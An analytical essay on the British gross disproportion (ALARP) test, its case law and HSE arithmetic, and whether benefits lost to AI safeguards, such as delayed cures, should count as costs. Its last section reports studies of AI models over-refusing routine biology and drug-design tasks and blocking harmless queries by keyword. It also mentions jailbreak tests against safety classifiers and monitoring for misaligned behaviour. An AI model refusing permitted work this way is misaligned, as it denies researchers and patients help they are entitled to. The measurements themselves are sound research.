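# Benefits Lost to AI Safeguards and the Gross Disproportion Test

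## What is the gross disproportion test, and what does it assume about costs?

The gross disproportion test is a rule of British health and safety law for deciding how far the operator of a dangerous activity must go to make it safer. The duty holder, usually an employer, is the person or firm that creates the risk and must control it. The duty holder must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice (what the duty holder gives up to adopt it) is grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. This means a measure is still required when the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the added safety is worth.

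The gross disproportion test sets out what "reasonably practicable" means, a phrase that Parliament wrote into safety statutes for mines and factories and later into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Judges developed the test in the 1930s and 1940s, in claims over coal mine accidents, and the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that these cases still shape how lawyers understand the 1974 Act. The Act says "so far as is reasonably practicable", while risk specialists usually write "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, applies the same test to both phrases. Researchers have recently proposed the test for advanced AI, where the thing given up for safety could be much larger than one firm's money.

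### Edwards v National Coal Board

The leading case is Edwards v National Coal Board, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A timberman was walking along an underground road in a colliery when a large part of its side fell and killed him. His widow sued. The fall came from a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. According to Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, this one was a fossilised tree. Miners knew that such slants existed, but the trial judge found that no inspection could have detected this one. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, unless the owner proved that this was not reasonably practicable.

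The Board had taken over the nation's mines less than a year before the accident. It argued that it could not prop and line every road in every mine in case one had a defect nobody could see. The widow's lawyers answered that cost was irrelevant and that evidence about the price of labour and timber was inadmissible. The trial judge sided with the Board. The three appeal judges unanimously reversed his decision, but they did not accept that cost was irrelevant.

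Lord Justice Asquith's test requires the owner to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", and must make this comparison before any accident happens. The word "gross" is Asquith's, but he was building on Lord Atkin's opinion in Coltness Iron v Sharp, a 1938 House of Lords case about a machine that stood unguarded for a few minutes during a repair. Lord Atkin had excused that owner because other forms of protection would have taken time, trouble and expense "so disproportionate" to a short exposure.

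The Board lost because it bore the burden of proof and offered too little evidence of risk or cost, either for this road or for its mines as a whole. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short case note, points out that the Board's officials had never considered whether to support the road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The judges disagreed about which roads the Board's calculation should have covered. Asquith thought it should cover all the Board's travelling roads, since nobody could predict where a slant would appear. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at the one road, and Lord Justice Singleton looked only at that road, which was four hundred yards long and had supports along about half its length.

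The case at the root of the test contains no calculation, and the arithmetic came from the regulator. Gilles finds that English judges still balance risk against cost by intuition, without figures. He doubts that the wording about disproportion leads to a different result in most negligence cases than simply weighing costs and benefits would.

### The rule as a formula

HSE puts Asquith's scales into a fraction in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a guide for its inspectors. Let S be the sacrifice, G the safety gain (the value of the harm that the measure can be expected to prevent), and k the disproportion factor. A duty holder may refuse the measure only if

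**S ÷ G > k**

With k at 1, this would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm adopts a measure when the benefits outweigh the costs. A k above 1 gives more weight to safety. At k = 3, a firm must spend up to £3 for each £1 of harm it expects to prevent. HSE's guidance for new inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Cases in between require judgement, but the presumption is always that the firm should adopt the measure.

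The factor k rises with the size of the risk. Tucker said in Edwards that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, and HSE takes this to mean that the larger the risk, the larger a disproportion must be to count as gross. It admits that no authoritative case law settles the point, and it has no fixed value for k or algorithm for finding one, only rules of thumb. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports that its nuclear specialists start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, figures that go back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

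HSE's worked example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others. Analysts put the likelihood of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 per year, or 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. To value a measure that removes the risk entirely, HSE multiplies the number of people in each group by a money value for preventing one such harm, then by the yearly likelihood, then by the 25 years.

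| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Gain over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

The safety gain is £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so with k at 10 it might be reasonably practicable for the company to spend up to about £93,000 on eliminating the risk of explosion. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor. The example uses 2003 money values and leaves out inflation and discounting, so the figure for the same plant would be larger at today's prices.

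The figure is only £93,000 for 20 lives because the accident is so unlikely. Twenty deaths at a likelihood of 1 in 4,000 come to 0.005 of an expected death. The result therefore depends on the accuracy of the 1 in 100,000 estimate, and for rare accidents the likelihood is the number analysts know least about. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a company which clears the threshold by less than that margin has no compelling case for refusal unless it used the extreme value. If the measure cost £150,000, the ratio would be about 16, which is above the threshold of 10. A likelihood three times higher would reduce the ratio to about 5, and the company would have to pay for the measure.

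A cost-benefit analysis cannot settle the matter alone. HSE does not accept one as an argument against a statutory duty, or as a justification for a risk that is intolerable in itself. Most decisions do not need one, because the duty holder follows recognised good practice in its industry. The analysis is most useful where good practice has not yet formed, and HSE gives new technology as an example.

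### Why the sacrifice stays modest

These rules rest on three assumptions about cost, which are easy to miss because they are nearly always true in a mine or a chemical plant.

One assumption is that the sacrifice is in money. Asquith's list also includes time and trouble, but in practice these become wages, training, maintenance and lost output, which a firm can price. Deaths and injuries are counted in G. HSE has separate rules for a measure that creates a danger of its own, but ordinarily the fraction compares lives with pounds, and k expresses how strongly the law favours the lives.

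The rules also assume that the sacrifice falls on one firm. HSE's checklist includes only costs that the duty holder incurs, not costs to other people, such as members of the public. (Whether that exclusion should hold for benefits lost to the whole of society is a separate question.) HSE disregards the firm's ability to pay, so that poor companies have to adopt the same measures as rich ones. Because only the firm's own costs count, S cannot exceed the loss of its whole business.

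Finally, the test assumes that the sacrifice ends. If a plant has to close while engineers fit a new guard, the firm may count only the production it loses during the closure. If production is merely postponed, it may count even less. Oil left in the field during work on a platform can still be extracted afterwards, so HSE lets the firm count roughly the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. HSE also expects firms to fit the work into planned maintenance where they can. Some losses continue after the work is done, such as when a guard makes a machine run more slowly. These count too, but they stop when the plant closes for good. HSE is suspicious of calculations that run beyond 50 years.

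HSE also says that it could not stop an undertaking by rejecting a design the business needs to achieve its essential purpose. The question then becomes how to reduce the risk of that design as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare. The test thus developed as a way to decide how to run a mine or plant safely, with the existence of the mine or plant more or less taken for granted.

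Even with the sacrifice limited in this way, some people who work under the test find it too demanding. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent panel that the Prime Minister commissioned to review British nuclear regulation, heard from many stakeholders that disputes over the words "reasonably practicable" cause risk aversion and add cost and time. These complaints come from interested parties and do not show how much safety the extra money bought. The government still accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations in the Taskforce's final report. In November 2025, it issued guidance with nine principles on applying ALARP in the nuclear sector (Burges Salmon, *Unlocking the future*, 2025).

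### What changes when the risk comes from AI

Here, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, from a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a pathogen to a halt in training a new model. The duty holder is usually the developer. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some researchers think sufficiently advanced AI poses one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in some hazardous industries must submit safety cases to HSE, which may reject one if the design does not reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable.

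AI developers currently tend to set their limits by capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review of the field. These thresholds are levels of ability in a model that trigger particular safeguards. But some people support bringing in the older standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, offers ALARP as a way to ease a problem with ordinary risk assessment, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. If there is even a negligible chance that releasing a model leads to existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite".

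ALARP probably cannot do this unaided. If the severity is infinite, G is infinite too, so S ÷ G is zero for any finite cost, and the developer must adopt every safeguard that lowers the chance of catastrophe at all. The formula gives a usable answer only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe. A second difficulty lies in S, the cost, which can include lost benefits. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which deals with complex computer models in safety-critical engineering, says that too much pessimism keeps out technology that could benefit society, while too much optimism raises the risk of catastrophic failure. In a mine, the benefit lost to excessive pessimism is some coal, but with AI it might be a cure for a disease.

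Suppose that an AI system would help to find such a cure, and that a safeguard delays the system by a year. Some patients who would have lived long enough to receive the cure die before it arrives. Their deaths are a cost of the safeguard, and they fit none of the three assumptions. The sacrifice consists of lives, so k no longer compares pounds with lives. It falls on anyone who might have had the disease, wherever they live, while the developer's accounts may show only a year of postponed revenue. The loss to those patients is also permanent, although the delay is temporary.

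The sacrifice may also be as large as the reduction in risk. The measure at HSE's chemical plant saves 0.005 of an expected death. If the plant made a medicine, and closing it to fit the measure created a 1 in 200 chance that one patient would die because they missed a dose, the expected loss of life would equal the gain. A long delay to AI raises the same possibility for humanity as a whole, because pandemics, nuclear war and other threats continue in the meantime, and advanced AI might have helped to prevent them.

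## Do benefits lost by the rest of society count as part of the cost?

Whether the test can take account of patients who die waiting for a delayed cure depends on whose losses count as part of the sacrifice. British institutions differ on this. HSE leaves out losses to the public when it judges a firm's calculation. The Ministry of Defence counts the loss of military capability, and judges in accident claims weigh the value of the defendant's activity to society. For nuclear power, HSE considered only the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits.

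### Only the duty holder's costs count

HSE's checklist for firms counts only the duty holder's own costs, so it excludes benefits lost by the rest of society. The safety benefits it counts are broader. They cover reduced harm to workers, the public and the wider community, and can also include the avoided expense of an evacuation or clean-up. The calculation therefore includes a neighbour's risk of dying in an explosion but omits anything the neighbour loses because of the safety measure.

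This question rarely matters in a chemical plant, since the public loses little when a firm fits a guard. But HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes its decisions, gives an example in which people could die. A railway operator that raises its fares may push some passengers into cars, which are less safe than trains. HSE does not expect the operator to consider this. The fare is only one of many things that determine how people travel, the operator controls none of the others, and it could not in practice work out the effect on overall risk. HSE adds that the Government could properly consider it.

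The same reasoning would exclude delayed cures. After an AI system is released, a patient's recovery still depends on drug companies, clinical trials, medicines regulators and hospitals, none of which the developer controls. The developer might reply that it knows more than a railway operator does, especially if it has told investors how many lives its system will save. That would weaken HSE's reason, but the rule on whose costs count would still apply.

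The rule on postponed production also shrinks the developer's own costs, because it lets a firm count only roughly the interest on the delay. Suppose a developer expects a new AI system to earn profits worth £10bn today, and a safeguard postpones the release by a year without changing the profits that follow. At 3.5 per cent, the lowest rate HSE accepts for discounting costs, the delay costs the developer about £340m. With HSE's 2003 figure of about £1.34m for preventing a death, and k at 10, the developer would have to accept the delay if it prevented more than about 25 expected deaths from AI. If a rival captured the market during that year, the developer could claim more, since it would lose those profits permanently. In either case, the patients who die during the delay do not affect the result, however many there are.

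HSE bases the deferral rule on the idea that a sacrifice is a cost the firm cannot recover, and nobody can recover a life lost during the delay. If HSE counted losses to the public at all, consistency would require it to count these deaths in full. Only the treatment of patients who survive the wait would count as deferred.

HSE takes a wider view when it proposes regulations. It says its assessment can then cover effects on society as well as on the firm, and that the costs of banning a product can include lost convenience or less choice for consumers. It also considers whether reducing one risk would increase another, as when a ban on one solvent leads firms to use a more hazardous one. HSE is not entirely consistent, because an appendix to the same document describes the costs of a regulation as those that duty holders unavoidably incur. Still, the strict exclusion is aimed at a firm that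 argues against a safety measure, and a public body deciding whether to require the measure of everyone has more freedom to consider losses to others.

### Lost capability in defence

The Ministry of Defence counts lost military capability as a cost, a kind of loss that HSE's checklist does not mention. Under the Ministry's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 105 Safety Risk Management* (2026), which covers munitions and explosives, the cost that a duty holder weighs against a reduction in risk "includes the loss of defence capability", wording that comes from the Ministry's standard for managing the safety of defence systems. The Ministry's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a procedure for equipment projects, also counts "penalties to military capability" as a cost.

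Other Ministry of Defence documents are narrower. The glossary in *Safety risk assessment and safe systems of work* defines ALARP without mentioning capability, and *JSP 815 Element 3* (September 2026), a general safety policy, describes the legal duty in terms of cost, time and effort. The training presentation *Journey to ALARP* includes lost capability in its definition of ALARP, but two slides later it limits the sacrifice to what the duty holder incurs in money, time or trouble.

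These two statements may be compatible. The armed forces exist to provide defence, so when a safety measure takes a ship or a missile out of service, the duty holder itself bears the loss, much as a mine operator bears the loss of coal. The public loses too, but the Ministry acts for the public in this matter. By contrast, the patients who would have received a cure are not part of a private AI developer's undertaking, and the developer does not answer to them. The defence rule is therefore a better precedent for a health service that runs its own AI system than for a company that sells one.

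The Ministry also puts no monetary value on capability. Its training example concerns equipment with 20 years of service left and an accident that would kill two people, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. At £2m per death, preventing the accident is worth £4,000 a year, or £80,000 over the 20 years. The Ministry's disproportion factors run from 1 for the lowest class of risk to 10 for the highest. With a factor of 6, the threshold is £480,000, so a modification costing £300,000 would be reasonably practicable. If fitting it also kept the equipment out of service for a year, the duty holder could add the value of the lost capability to the £300,000, but the example gives no figure for that value.

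For cases like this, the Ministry of Defence suggests a scoring method. Assessors weight each factor, score every option on each one, multiply the scores by the weights, and choose the option with the highest total. The weight they give to capability could easily decide the outcome. An AI developer that used this method to count lost cures would be deciding how much weight to give its own strongest argument.

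Capability can still be restricted even if its loss counts as a cost. If a risk is not tolerable and ALARP, the Ministry of Defence's procedure is to ask next whether limiting how the forces use the equipment would make it so. The equivalent for AI would be to release a system with some uses blocked before arguing that the full system is worth the risk.

### Social value in negligence

English judges have long considered benefits to other people when they decide whether someone was negligent. Lord Justice Asquith did so in Daborn v Bath Tramways (1946), three years before Edwards. A woman driving a wartime ambulance with its steering wheel on the left was turning right when an overtaking bus hit her. Because she sat on the left, she could not give a proper hand signal to drivers behind her on the right. The Court of Appeal held that she had not been negligent. The country was short of ambulances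 and had to use the vehicles it could get. Asquith reasoned that an important enough purpose can justify an abnormal risk. He observed that if trains ran at five miles an hour there would be fewer accidents, but national life would become intolerably slow.

His formula in Edwards lists only money, time and trouble. The two cases may differ because Edwards concerned a statutory duty, while Daborn concerned the general duty to take reasonable care, which left judges more room to consider all the circumstances.

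Watt v Hertfordshire County Council (1954) comes closer to the problem of delayed cures. A woman lay trapped under a heavy vehicle a few hundred yards from a fire station. The lorry designed to carry the station's heavy jack was out on another job, so the crew loaded the jack onto an ordinary lorry and could not secure it. When the driver braked, the jack moved and injured a fireman. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim. Lord Justice Denning said that saving life or limb justifies taking considerable risk, but thought the fireman would have won if the accident had happened in a commercial business with no emergency.

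In Watt, as with a cure, the benefit was saving somebody else's life, and waiting would have endangered that person. But the fire service knew who needed help and what a delay might do to her. It risked injury to a few men whose job was rescue, and nobody was making a profit. An AI developer would impose a risk on strangers for benefits that it predicts and expects to sell. Denning's remark about commercial businesses suggests that a court would be less generous to the developer, although a company that could show a real emergency would have a better argument than one that was simply early to market.

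In Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council (2003), an 18-year-old broke his neck diving into shallow water at a country park. The council had prohibited swimming in the lake and had planned to plant over its beaches to keep people out of the water. The House of Lords held that the council did not owe him a duty to do this. Lord Hoffmann said that the social value of the activity should be weighed, along with the likelihood and seriousness of an injury and the cost of precautions. Most visitors used the beaches harmlessly, and the planting would have taken the beaches away from them. Under HSE's checklist, the only cost would have been the council's modest bill for the planting.

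Under section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, a court deciding whether a defendant should have taken a precaution may consider whether requiring it would prevent or limit a "desirable activity" or discourage people from helping with it. The court does not have to give these effects any particular weight. The section covers only civil claims, in negligence and for breach of statutory duty, so it gives no defence to an employer whom HSE prosecutes under the 1974 Act.

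The negligence balance also differs from the gross disproportion test in its burden of proof and its weighting. A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant took too little care, and the court weighs risk, cost and social value with no declared bias towards any of them. Under the 1974 Act, the employer bears the burden of proof and has to show that the disproportion is gross. Gilles doubts that the wording changes many results, but that doubt applies to cases where the cost is money and both methods give the same result. The methods seem less likely to agree when most of the cost falls on the public, because the negligence balance includes that cost and HSE's version of the gross disproportion test leaves it out.

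Another limitation of negligence law for AI is that courts usually apply it after someone has suffered harm, and it influences defendants through the threat of damages. That threat is weak if the harm would exceed what the developer could pay, and no court would exist to hear a claim after an existential catastrophe.

### Is the test a form of cost-benefit analysis?

Whether HSE is right to leave out costs to the public depends partly on what the test is for. Social cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to compare policies, counts gains and losses to everyone affected, in money where possible, and favours a policy whose gains exceed its losses. HSE uses the same money values but excludes other people's costs and multiplies the safety gain by k.

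An economist could object that this buys too little safety for the money. With k at 10, a firm may have to spend £13m to prevent one death that HSE values at £1.34m, and the same sum might prevent several deaths elsewhere. HSE accepts that it cannot address this objection. When it considers whether a railway operator should invest in safety, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service, because that is a question for the Government. The value of preventing a death is also an estimate of what people would pay for safety. In 2001 HSE used £1m, which means that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. A factor of 10 means spending £100 on a reduction that the person values at £10.

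HSE defends the higher figure mainly by pointing to uncertainty. It argues that a bias towards safety helps to compensate for imprecise estimates, which do more damage when the risk is large. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations, warns that the estimated frequency of an accident may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. HSE also believes that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each. An economist could accept both points but prefer to include them in the safety gain, where everyone can see them. HSE already does this for cancer by doubling the value of preventing a death. Analysts who raise both the safety gain and k because of the same concern count it twice.

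Another defence of k is that it protects people from those who endanger them for gain. An employer who saves money by leaving a roof unsupported keeps the saving, while the miner underneath runs the risk. On this view, k would remain above 1 even if every estimate were exact. HSE comes close to this position when it describes an "equity-based" approach, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It combines that approach with weighing costs and benefits, so its guidance supports both readings to some extent.

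If the gross disproportion test is cost-benefit analysis with a margin for error, leaving out the public's losses, such as lost cures, is a shortcut that stops being reasonable when those losses are large. If the test protects people from risks that others impose on them, the exclusion is easier to defend, because a firm should not be able to excuse endangering one group by pointing to benefits for another. But anyone who defends it this way has to explain why patients have no similar claim against a rule that keeps a cure from them. One possible answer is that the firm did not cause their disease, though patients would probably not accept it.

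### Weighing the benefits first

The benefits of an activity could also count at an earlier stage, when a public body decides whether the activity should take place at all. In paragraph 68 of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE explains that it analysed only the safeguards that nuclear power stations should have, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Similarly, people may object to a project such as an airport on safety grounds when their real complaint is that others will get the benefits, and HSE may advise that the political system is the better place to settle such a dispute.

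Radiation protection makes this separation a formal principle. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, distinguishes between justification and optimisation. Justification means that a decision that changes people's radiation exposure should do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. In Britain, nobody may begin a new type of practice involving radiation until the government has found it justified. In 2010 the Secretary of State found two nuclear reactor designs justified, and Parliament approved the decision. Safety regulators assessed the designs separately.

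Benefits still have some influence at the second stage. A doctor justifies a scan by what it may reveal about the patient, and hospital staff then choose the lowest dose that gives a readable image, because an unreadable one would expose the patient to radiation for nothing. HSE's remark about a firm's essential purpose is similar. HSE may have to accept a process that uses more dangerous components if only those components will produce what the firm exists to make, and the firm must then reduce the risk of that process as far as is reasonably practicable.

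An AI developer could try to rely on this remark by describing its essential purpose as building the most capable system possible. Any safeguard that limited the system's capability would then conflict with that purpose. HSE's guidance gives this argument little support, because HSE expects most firms to have several ways of achieving their purpose. If the developer's purpose is to help scientists find medicines, for example, a narrower system might achieve it with less risk. The outcome depends on how broadly the purpose is described, and the developer should not be the only one to describe it.

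The separation works best when a safeguard does not limit the activity. A containment building does not stop a nuclear reactor from producing electricity, so Parliament can approve nuclear power and leave the building to engineers and inspectors. Some AI safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft, are similar. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also blocks some useful research, so it removes a small part of the benefit. A halt in training removes all of the benefit for as long as it lasts, so it is a decision about the activity itself. HSE does not draw a sharp line between controlling an activity and deciding whether to allow it either. It prefers measures that avoid a hazard, and says that nobody may pursue an activity just because there is a way to control it.

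### Risks that benefits cannot justify

HSE's framework also has an upper limit, above which HSE treats a risk as unacceptable and would rule out the activity whatever its benefits. As a guideline, the limit is a chance of death of 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below it is the tolerable region, where people accept a risk in return for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods or electricity, on condition that the duty holder keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Where the chance of death is about 1 in a million per year, the risk is broadly acceptable and HSE normally asks for little more.

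HSE expects the disproportion factor to rise with risk, from at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable level to at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Beyond that boundary, HSE rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify the risk, so adding lost cures to the sacrifice would not help a developer, however many there were.

Paragraph 122 of *Reducing risks, protecting people* allows one exception. An activity in the unacceptable region may continue if the duty holder can modify it to reduce the risk, or if there are "exceptional reasons" for retaining it. HSE does not define that phrase there, but the document does say that rescuers may briefly face risks at this level while saving lives, so a benefit measured in lives can sometimes matter even in this region. That example involves trained people and a short period, though, and HSE offers it as a case for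 using common sense.

The Ministry of Defence has a similar exception and has done more to explain it. It allows an intolerable risk only in "extraordinary circumstances", and equipment projects must first show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry has also tried to define exceptional circumstances in its training material. The wording is muddled, but it appears to mean cases where stopping an activity would endanger safety or national security more than continuing it. Once those circumstances end, the activity must stop.

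These limits could matter a great deal for AI. If a system had a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction over ten years, each person's chance of dying from it would be about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times HSE's guideline for the public. HSE warns that its figures are guidelines and that other concerns usually settle the matter first. Even so, the developer would need exceptional reasons to continue, and on the Ministry's definition it would have to show that the world would be in more danger without the system. Faster cures for ordinary diseases might qualify if they saved enough lives, but the exception seems to have been written for temporary emergencies.

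### When no legislature has decided

Parliament could weigh the benefits of nuclear power before HSE considered the safeguards. No legislature has made a comparable decision about whether anyone should build advanced AI, and this affects each way of treating lost benefits.

If only the developer's own costs count, nobody is responsible for considering the patients. HSE can leave the public's losses out of a firm's calculation because the Government can consider them separately. With AI, the Government may never do so. The test could then require a delay of many years whenever the developer's loss was not grossly disproportionate to the risk, even if the delay caused more deaths than it prevented. Supporters of the protective reading might accept this result, but it would be hard to defend as a way of saving lives.

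If lost benefits count, the developer has to estimate them, and it has an interest in a high estimate. The burden of proof gives some protection, as does HSE's precautionary approach, which bars a firm from using cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure if the information about a serious risk is too uncertain. But this approach deals with uncertainty about the danger. HSE has no equivalent for uncertainty about benefits because its rules leave out the public's benefits. A regulator would need its own evidence about what a safeguard delays and for how long. It would also need to decide whether to apply the factor k, which HSE designed for money, to deaths from delay.

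The benefits may belong to an earlier decision about whether to build advanced AI at all, but nobody has made that decision. One response is to treat the lack of a decision as permission, which is how most new technologies begin. Developers would then take the technology's existence for granted and apply the test only to their safeguards. A halt in training would fall outside the test because it questions the activity itself. The other response is to follow British radiation law, under which nobody may start a new practice until the government has found that its benefits outweigh the harm. Those who want to build advanced AI would then have to justify it first, and they would have a proper place to present the case for faster cures.

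HSE defines its limit for the public in terms of risks that people bear "in the wider interest of society". This assumes that the people who face the risk belong to the society that gets the benefits, and can vote on the terms. But even a single country's decision about AI could lead to the deaths of people who had no part in it, including people in other countries killed by a catastrophe and patients who die because of a delay.

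## What do AI safeguards hold back, and how many lives could that cost?

To estimate how many patients die because a safeguard delays a cure, we need to know the length of the delay, which varies greatly between safeguards. A chatbot filter may refuse one harmless request in two thousand, while a ten-year moratorium would delay every benefit that depends on more advanced AI. Most of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern filters, but the largest claims about lost lives concern pauses and moratoriums, for which the evidence is mainly estimates and arguments.

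### Filters that refuse requests

Developers screen users' requests and models' answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, but both problems have shrunk quickly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Exstill* (2026), a technical paper that includes a review of how large developers screen their traffic, Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computing. A later version added only about 1 per cent to the computing and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries over a month of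 use.

The developer pays for the computing in money, as the gross disproportion test assumes. OpenAI also pays for computing to monitor its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and it reports that this cost is significant.

The 0.05 per cent is an average over all requests, most of which have nothing to do with biology. Refusals are far more common in research that could lead to medicines, because knowing how to cure a disease overlaps with knowing how to cause it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

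When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker model. It had concluded that Fable 5 could help a researcher develop a treatment, but could also give someone making a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, saw refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. In tests by Artificial Analysis, another independent company, Fable 5 passed about 8 per cent of all tasks to the weaker model, most of them science questions.

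In August, Anthropic released a more precise classifier that reduced biology-related handovers by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Users can now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, and doctors get more help with clinical work. The model still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The people who lose most from this filter are therefore those whose work might produce a cure, and their loss is hard to see in an average over all users.

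Refusals do not always become rarer over time, either. Anthropic filters some requests about building advanced AI models, and at first users could not see when it did. After complaints, it made the filters visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." It warned that harmless requests might trigger the filters more often while it adapted them to new threats.

Several research groups have measured how often models refuse ordinary biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The test included 61 routine tasks from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. Another 46 tasks concealed a hazard. One was a request for help producing a protein whose attached sequence was that of a toxin. Nearly every combination refused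 the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hidden hazards.

Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model began reasoning about the task. The two rates were also closely correlated across models (0.91), which suggests that the filters react more to words such as "pathogen" than to the biology. If so, they block useful research without stopping much of the danger. However, the test deliberately used hazards that are hard for a filter to detect, so it does not show that filters miss openly dangerous requests. The routine tasks also carried some risk, and Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might want to refuse some of them. One of the paper's authors, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering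 as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, so at least one of the researchers is affected by the problem they measured.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared models more directly by changing only the target of each task. Each of its 47 protein-design tasks has three versions, which target a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from an especially dangerous organism. On identical prompts, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

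They also scored how well each model told dangerous prompts from harmless ones, using Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refused every dangerous prompt and no harmless one would score 1, and a model that refused everything would score 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dangerous prompts.

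*BioFirewall* (2026), a study in which models screened biological sequences, reports a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Much of the research blocked by the stricter model was therefore lost for little or no gain in safety. A developer that wanted to drop a filter because it blocked too much research would first have to explain why it could not use a more accurate one.

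Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step ends an AI system's whole run, so even a low refusal rate can matter when a run has many steps. If a filter refused 5 per cent of steps at random, only about 60 per cent of ten-step runs would finish. But a scientist whose run stops can reword the request, use another model or do the step by hand. The benchmarks count refusals, but converting a refusal rate into months of delay also requires knowing how often scientists find a way round them.

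### Restricted access

Developers can also keep the filters for the public and give a less restricted version to people they have vetted. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes, including one for the life sciences. This arrangement could make the benefits lost to a filter very small, since drug researchers would get the full model.

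How much benefit is lost depends on how quickly the programmes grow and whom they admit. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biology and chemistry researchers are limited to its weaker Opus models for now. The company is setting up a programme with the US government to give life science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants.

Scientists outside the United States may wait longer. *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher's post on OpenAI's user forum, says that since the release of GPT-5.6 the company's tools have often blocked even requests to debug code or summarise results, and that its trusted access scheme seems to be open only to Americans. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another post on the forum, argues that the restrictions are especially hard on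 scientists in countries such as Brazil, who already have less access to software and laboratory supplies. These individual complaints show what kind of loss occurs but not how common it is.

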